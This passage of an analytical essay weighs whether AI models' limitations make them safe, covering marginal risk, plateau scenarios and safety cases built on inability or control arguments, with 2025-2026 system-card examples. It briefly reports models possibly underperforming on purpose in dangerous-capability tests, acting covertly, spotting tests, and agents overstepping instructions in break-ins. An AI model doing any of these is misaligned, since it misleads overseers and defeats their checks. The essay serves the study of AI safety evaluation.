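Much of the difference seems to come from who suffers when mistakes are made. Cruise lost its permits and then its business, whereas Michigan's errors harmed the people it accused of fraud. So the incentive that Kapoor and Narayanan describe is probably strong when a company's customers or regulators can punish it, and weak when an institution makes decisions about people who can't go elsewhere. Individuals can also be careless even when they bear the risk themselves, like those who gave OpenClaw their passwords.

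Criminals have even less reason to wait. Growth has been average and American unemployment is below 5%, so the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument that AI will change the economy slowly. But he considers AI's dangers abnormal. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", and they rely on defences rather than slow adoption to protect us from misuse.

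### What does a model add to existing tools?

Whether defences will be enough depends on marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond that from existing models and other technology. Marginal risk takes into account both what one person gains from a model, known as uplift, and how well everyone else is protected.

Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 fraudulent emails and a filter stops 99% of them, so 10 arrive. With a language model he sends 10,000, and 100 arrive. The model's marginal risk is the 90 extra emails that arrive. If the filter improves and stops 99.9%, the number that arrive falls back to 10, even though the model is as capable as before.

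Kapoor and Narayanan discuss marginal risk in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). With a larger group of researchers, they had concluded that openly available models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically, because good tools already existed. The group did find a substantial marginal risk from sexual images made of people without their consent. A program that makes such images doesn't need to plan or reason, and its mistakes do little to protect the person in the picture.

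The conclusion about cybersecurity needs another look. The older tools find flaws, often by feeding a program unexpected input until it breaks, but they don't plan an attack and carry it through a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview planned and carried out such an attack in AISI's simulation in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition, and warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk because they are poorly defended.

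If regulators compare each new model only with the one before it, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. The comparison with existing technology therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before language models.

Weak models add least when nobody can check their answers. Kapoor and Narayanan describe tests in which they had models write computer code again and again until an automatic checker accepted an attempt. With a slightly imperfect checker, performance in many realistic settings stopped improving and then fell after about ten attempts. A simple formula shows one reason why more attempts can disappoint. If a model is right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction *f* of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts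 is right with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With a checker that passes one wrong answer in twenty, a model that is right 30% of the time ends up with a right answer in about 90% of cases, while one that is right 1% of the time does so in only about 17%. Poor checks therefore hold back a weak model much more than a strong one. This supports the optimists' case in biology, where results are much harder to check than in hacking.

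### Harm depends on where people use a model

Engineers who work on cars or aircraft usually judge a system's safety in a particular setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which engineers assess for certain roads, speed limits and weather. The paper contrasts this "downstream" work with "upstream" work on leading AI models, in which researchers ask general questions, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

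Kapoor and Narayanan think work on the model itself can't settle most questions about misuse. A fraudulent email may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should open a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which is never shown to the model that wrote the email. To make a model refuse all such requests, developers would have to make it refuse to write emails. So the best defences are outside the model, in filters and lists of dangerous websites.

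*AI safety is not a model property* allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It also says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a critic accepts many of its points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so nobody should rule out either kind in advance.

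The argument also undermines the inference that weak AI is safe. If safety usually depends on where people use a model, nobody can show that a model is safe by listing the things it does badly. Michigan's fraud detection system did great harm without any general intelligence, while OpenAI's tests with its coding product's software suggested that a strong model can be fairly safe in a well-designed setting.

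### Which harms would a plateau rule out?

The argument from weakness would be much stronger if AI stopped improving. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne examine that possibility in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

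If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways that could happen. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (the plateau), or people might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would.

One can estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these protections fails, given that the others have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the estimate is about 6%. If a plateau became 90% likely and nothing else changed, the estimate would fall to a little over 1%. Evidence of a lasting plateau would therefore greatly reduce the estimated risk of extinction, but anyone unsure of the plateau would still need the other protections.

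It is uncertain whether AI progress will plateau. A computing veteran writing in Persuasion argues that nearly all real processes eventually stop improving, so AI can't improve itself without limit. That is probably true, but it doesn't show where improvement would stop. AI could level off far above human ability, just as aircraft speeds levelled off only after aircraft had become far faster than birds.

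If the level turned out to be that of late 2026, these would be the likely effects:

| Harm | Would a plateau rule it out? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by an AI far more capable than people | Yes, while it lasted | No such system would exist |
| A weapon or cyberattack that kills many people | No | Skilled people could keep finding better ways to use the same models |
| Break-ins by agents that overstep their instructions | No | Existing models have already done this |
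| Fraud and theft | No | Criminals already use models, and more could learn to |
| Wrong decisions and lost data | No | More organisations would rely on models that still make mistakes |

An AI that couldn't cause human extinction could still do terrible harm. The Breakthrough Journal article describes a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that an AI couldn't cause extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. But such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The article concludes that people shouldn't judge AI safety by whether humanity would survive.

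A plateau would also help with those other harms. Defenders could study one generation of models for years instead of months, and a hospital could test a tool without starting again after each release.

### A direct defence of the inference

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues more directly that AI's limits protect us from extinction. He responds to two 2025 publications, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predict or warn of disaster from superhuman AI. He says such warnings assume that AI will improve itself at a rapidly accelerating rate, become far more intelligent than people, and pursue aims that are deadly to us. He argues that nobody has observed any of these things in sixty years of discussion.

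He thinks models' well-known failings don't point towards them either. Models make things up because they complete patterns with too much confidence. They also flatter users, which he takes as a sign of too much deference rather than ambition. These are serious engineering problems, but he is right that a made-up fact, such as a false birthday, isn't evidence of a hostile mind.

His evidence against an approaching explosion of intelligence is weaker. One of his graphs shows steady progress without any sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known relationship between computing power and a model's errors, instead of measuring progress directly. If AI had begun speeding up its own research without changing the growth in computing power, the line would have looked the same.

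He also compares spending on research and development with gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6. But the shrinking gains may show only that the test has become too easy, since a model that already answers 90% of the questions correctly can gain at most 10 more points.

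El Louadi's best argument is that the lack of evidence should lower our estimate of the danger. How much depends on how likely we would be to have seen evidence by now if the danger were real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will start an explosion of self-improvement within ten years. If she thinks a coming explosion would have only a 5% chance of showing clear signs by now, their absence lowers her estimate to about 19%. If she thinks that chance is 50%, her estimate falls to about 11%. For most of the sixty years, no machine could have shown such signs, so their absence in that time tells us very little.

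El Louadi published the paper in November 2025, and its factual claims quickly became dated. A year later, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from the models. That is still far from a machine improving itself without people, but it should make anyone who reasons as he does less confident.

His conclusion is also narrower than "AI is safe". He divides risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and the concentration of power, and speculative ones, such as superintelligence. His table doesn't include terrorists or hackers who use today's models, although that danger doesn't require self-improving AI or hostile machines.

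### What does a false alarm cost?

People who think AI's limits will protect us often add that needless alarm does harm too. El Louadi says it draws money and attention away from present harms, helps large companies present themselves as the only responsible ones, and leads the public to accept those harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. In its 2025 commentary, Brookings made a similar point about researchers' limited resources.

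Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about the powers that governments might take. Dangerous AI would be harder to keep from spreading than nuclear weapons, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. A government that seriously tried would have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download, and keep adding controls as the technology spread. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption, which later made online banking and shopping possible, and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software.

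The Persuasion writer adds that an AI able to help design a deadly virus might also help develop vaccines against it, so banning such systems could leave us less safe. This is a serious argument about capable AI, but someone who thinks models are too limited to help make a virus can't easily claim that slowing them down would soon deprive us of a universal vaccine.

These costs vary widely between precautions. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, a $10 billion precaution is worth it, on these figures alone, when it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point. A $100 million precaution needs to lower it by only a hundredth of a point. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, which Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, would be useful even if AI never helped terrorists, because they might try to make a biological weapon without it. A ban on all powerful models would need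 much stronger evidence to justify it.

They acknowledge a weakness in their preferred policy, resilience. It requires many parts of government to pass laws, pay for defences and share information, and they think the US federal government is bad at this. If they are right, defences may adapt too slowly for their argument to hold.

### How long does the protection last?

The case that limits protect people is strongest for an AI that would have to defeat humanity by itself. OpenAI's agents couldn't keep to a sensible plan for a few days, and a takeover would probably require much more. Limits also protect people from a lone amateur who can't tell whether a model's instructions are right, as the biology trial suggested. And they help when a regulator or a customer can penalize a careless company for its mistakes, which gives the company a reason to wait.

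This protection lasts only as long as the limit it depends on, unless people use the time to build better defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. Once a leading model can run a new kind of attack, a hospital may therefore have only those few months to prepare, even if the model is still bad at other things.

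## When does "the model cannot do it" count as a sound safety argument?

AI researchers have borrowed the method engineers use to persuade regulators that a dangerous machine is safe enough to run. It replaces a general impression that a model is too weak to do harm with a series of claims that other people can check. AI companies argued loosely for years that their models were too weak to be dangerous, but since 2025 they have had to abandon that argument for some of the harms that worry them most.

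### What a safety case has to show

Engineers define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for "a given application in a given operating environment". The operator of a reactor therefore has to show only that the reactor is safe when staff run it in a certain way, not that nuclear power is safe in general. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers keep revising a safety case until they take the system out of service.

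Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to AI in *Safety Cases*. They ask a developer to state how long it will offer a system, and to show that the chance of a catastrophe in that time is below an agreed limit, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. They want lower limits for worse outcomes, so an argument good enough for the risk of a costly cyberattack may be far too weak for the risk of human extinction.

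They describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use, and compare them with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond:

- *Inability:* the robber is an infant. The AI system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- *Control:* the robber is in jail. The system might be able to cause the harm, but monitoring and other restrictions stop it.
- *Trustworthiness:* the robber doesn't steal. The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
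- *Deference:* the head of the security company says the diamond is safe. A trusted AI adviser vouches for the system.

An inability argument in this sense has to hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction, so a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a bomb doesn't support it. Clymer and colleagues think such arguments are practical and can be very strong, but they rate them "weak" for more powerful systems. An AI that could do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities. The argument is therefore easiest to make for models that people have the least reason to use, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

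### From a harm to a test

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what an inability argument about cyberattacks would look like. Their template has five main steps:

1. *Describe the harm.* The developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses a model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
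2. *Identify the capability it needs.* The model would have to raise that person to at least the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
3. *Choose a proxy test.* Nobody can let a model attack a real power station, so the developer uses practice challenges in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.
4. *Set a threshold.* The developer finds out how well non-experts and apprentices do on the challenges with only an internet search to help them. The inability claim fails if the model lifts non-experts to the apprentices' level.
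5. *Leave a margin.* The developer sets the limit below the level that would be dangerous, in case someone later gets more out of the model.

Suppose that non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 15%, the claim looks sound. If they solve 38%, they are still below the apprentices, but slightly better software could close the gap. A careful developer might therefore set the limit at 25%. Even that might not be enough without a thorough search for better ways to use the model, because better software improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows by much more than any margin in this example would cover.

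Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest attacks first, arguing that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern for harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that a model's abilities rise together. A model might be useless to a beginner who can't recognise a bad answer and still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the template measures how skilled an attacker becomes, and that future versions should measure how many attacks he can carry out as well. A model could let a competent criminal attack 100 companies in the time he used to spend on one, even if it taught him nothing new.

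They list several other ways the argument could fail. Commercial pressure might lead a company to choose tests its model does badly on. A hostile government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers don't have. No one can test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on companies watching for new attacks and withdrawing the model if necessary. Companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a model, and they can't withdraw one that they have let people download.

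In the template, every claim is either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities instead, which would make the argument look less secure. Suppose the argument depends on six claims: that the developer chose the right scenarios, tests and threshold, drew out the model's full ability, scored the results correctly, and can expect no important changes before the next review. If the developer is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. If a failed argument left a 1% chance of catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 0.26%, well above the 0.1% limit in Clymer and colleagues' example. To get below that limit, the developer would need to be more than 98% sure of each claim.

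The exercise still has some use because a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the claim she rejects, which she can't do when a company says only that its model performed poorly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a similar sketch and warns that such a safety case might be neither sufficient nor sound, even for the models of the time.

### How developers came to rely on it less

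Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* called the older and looser practice "safety-through-incompetence". Companies tested their models for dangerous knowledge and treated low scores as an implicit reason to release them. The scores then rose too quickly for this to work. LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory biology, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts scored with internet access. A high score removes the evidence that a model is too ignorant to be dangerous, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year.

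Anthropic stopped relying on one such argument in May 2025. Its policy sets out AI Safety Levels, groups of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model with the third level of protection. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could help someone make a weapon. In the laboratory trial that summer, beginners with access to leading models did no better than those without, so the models may have lacked the ability. An inability argument fails when a developer can't support it, even if its conclusion is true.

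OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as "High", the second-highest level in its safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* described the same precaution for cyberattacks.

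OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, went further. It classified GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the framework, seven months after the first "High" model. OpenAI still released Astra, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had replaced an inability argument with a control argument. Astra's safety now depends on whether the refusals and access rules hold, because the model no longer lacks the dangerous abilities.

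Shlegeris was therefore largely right about the dangers companies were testing for in early 2025. But companies still used inability arguments for higher thresholds that they believed their models hadn't reached.

### The claim about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic made such a claim when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic explained earlier that month that a model at CB-2 could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

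The card's summary gives two main reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic also judged to be below CB-2, and it still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for other recent models, so it isn't relying on the model's inability alone.

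A comparison with an earlier model is convincing when the new model is clearly weaker. When Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it could point out that Sonnet did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. It couldn't make the same kind of argument for Opus 5.5, which matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on many tests.

The new claim also depends on how sure Anthropic was about the older models. In June it said its judgment about Mythos 5 was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". On 1 September it said it held its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Suppose Anthropic was 85% sure that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, and 95% sure that Opus 5.5 hadn't improved enough to cross it. It should then be about 81% sure that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold.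 After five releases judged this way, its confidence would fall to about 66%, unless new tests provided independent evidence.

Anthropic has also changed the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to cover models that could assist moderately resourced teams that had expert help, and now covers models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is easier to apply, but it seems to raise the threshold, because a model can help a team substantially without replacing its best scientist. Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold, although a model that helps a well-resourced team wouldn't necessarily help a moderately resourced one.

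The weaknesses may not last. The summary of the Opus 5.5 card doesn't list them, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports those Anthropic gave for Opus 5, released in July. That model checked its own work needlessly and made projects too complicated. An expert who knows when to tell a model to stop could probably reduce both problems. If Opus 5.5 has similar weaknesses, they would protect us less from a government laboratory than from an amateur.

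### What critics say, and how the companies answer

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2025 that the companies' test reports mostly didn't support their claims that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The companies published results, some of which looked strong, but usually didn't explain why those results meant a model was safe. A reader can't conclude much from a model's 75% score on a biology test unless the company also says what score would have worried it.

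The companies partly answered Stein-Perlman by giving up the claim. Within months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. Stein-Perlman then turned to the safeguards they were relying on instead. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards worked against misuse, but that Google DeepMind had explained almost nothing about its safeguards.

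In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism of five companies' safety policies as they stood by March 2025. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the views are their own. They object that the companies treat a model's measured abilities as its actual abilities and make no allowance for tests that miss something. To illustrate this, they insert the missing qualifier "{we believe}" into the companies' own sentences, such as a claim that a set of protections is appropriate.

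They also doubt that any single missing ability can rule out a harm. Deep practical knowledge of biology might be enough to engineer a dangerous germ, but so might a strong ability to learn new skills, or to plan a long project and delegate the work. A developer who shows that a model lacks the first ability has not shown that it lacks the other two. An inability argument is therefore reassuring only if every route to the harm requires at least one ability the model lacks.

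Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates of the total risk, of the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, and of the risk they are willing to accept. Goemans and colleagues instead chose a verbal limit for their template, because nobody can yet measure such risks reliably and a figure would suggest more rigour than exists. Both have a point, but a phrase such as "with some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong, so it is hard to show later that a company using only such phrases was wrong. Even a rough numerical range would make this easier.

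Anthropic's later documents answer some of these criticisms. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that a policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, splits its argument about misaligned models into separate claims, each marked with a phrase such as "unlikely" or "very unlikely". It also lists ways the argument might be wrong, such as models being better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, or realising more often that they are being tested.

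However, outsiders find judgments of overall risk harder to check than test scores. In a review of Opus 5, thezvi complained that its autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Anthropic would presumably reply that saturated tests leave it no choice but to use judgment. That is true, but it is also a reason to build harder tests before releasing the next model.

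### Five conditions

These arguments and their failures suggest five conditions that "the model cannot do it" has to meet before anyone should rely on it:

1. *The claim names a harm.* It says who might do what to whom, because an ability that a burglar needs may be irrelevant to a fraudster. Without this, nobody can choose a test.
2. *Testers tried hard to draw out the ability.* They have to do at least as well as the people the claim is about. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on examples of the task, done by people, and seeing whether it can then do it. Testers also have to consider whether a model is underperforming on purpose. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that current models were very unlikely to do so. By February 2026, Anthropic was checking a sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for signs of it, according to thezvi,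 in *Claude Opus 4.6*.
3. *A margin remains.* The model should be clearly below the dangerous level, since users will find better ways to use it. Developers can measure the margin by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing where it starts to fail.
4. *The claim expires.* A new model, a better harness or a newly published technique should trigger another review. Clymer and colleagues would also set an end date and let auditors withdraw approval early. A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a claim about one needs a much larger margin from the start.
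5. *Outsiders can check it.* The developer chooses the tests, interprets them and profits from the release, so its own word is not enough.

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to meet the last condition. They cite the RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The inquiry criticised the aircraft's safety case and proposed "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read both a safety case and a risk case, with independent experts paid to argue that the AI system is dangerous.

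### Two claims put to the test

Here is how the five conditions apply to Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 and to the popular claim that language models can't reason and are therefore safe:

| Condition | "Opus 5.5 cannot replace the experts needed for a new biological or chemical weapon" | "Language models cannot reason, so they are safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Names a harm | Yes | No |
| Strong elicitation | Partly | No |
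| Leaves a margin | Doubtful | No |
| Expires | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can check it | Only to a small extent | Partly |

Anthropic's claim does well on the first and fourth conditions. It concerns one kind of harm and one model, and Anthropic makes a new judgment for each major release. Anthropic hasn't published the weights of Opus 5.5, so unless someone steals them, it can withdraw the model if the judgment proves wrong.

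Elicitation is harder to judge. Developers can run tests that outsiders usually can't. Anthropic, for example, used a version of Opus 5.5 with less safety training to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. But its claim is about new weapons, and the people most likely to develop those include government scientists, who might get more out of the model than Anthropic's testers did. The margin is also doubtful, because Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 "remains far from" replacing its own research staff but didn't say the same about weapons experts.

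The weakest part of the claim is its outside checking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had 10 business days and examined only what the model might do for AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR also said it was not trying to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. The card cites outside testing to support Anthropic's judgment about AI research, but not its judgment about weapons.

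Later findings about AI research show why a longer look matters. In September, Anthropic wrote that its own measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development because of AI, and that outside testing was consistent with this. In November, METR published a much longer study, conducted inside the company, which estimated that the pace had very roughly doubled, mostly because of the models. Both statements may be true, since METR's estimate is rough and Anthropic's threshold requires a sustained effect. But METR, with more time and access, reached a less comforting conclusion than the one in the card. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a similar study of the weapons claim.

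Some secrecy is justified here, because a full account of what Opus 5.5 gets wrong about weapons could help someone correct those errors. But that is a reason to show the evidence privately to government specialists rather than leave the judgment to the developer. Amodei has committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI has promised to do the same.

I would therefore treat Anthropic's statement as a reasonable provisional judgment about one model, backed by safeguards in case it is wrong.

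The claim about reasoning fails the first condition. "Safe" could refer to fraud, a pandemic or human extinction, and the claim leaves unclear which of these requires reasoning, or how much. Reasoning is also left undefined, so nobody can measure how far a model is from having it. People who make the claim often cite tests that didn't bring out the models' full abilities, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that better software later solved without a mistake. And because the claim covers every language model and has no end date, no new result requires them to reconsider it.

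Apple's claim is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's. Apple's researchers described their puzzles in enough detail for an outsider to spot the unsolvable ones within weeks. Anyone can test a public model on a puzzle, but very few people can test one on designing a new weapon.

Someone who believes that models' weak reasoning protects us could turn this into a proper inability argument. In March 2026, they might have said that no language model could complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network with the tools and budget AISI provided. That claim is about a specific harm, and AISI could check it. It would also have needed a safety margin, because the best models were already getting about halfway. It would have become false in April, when Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack.
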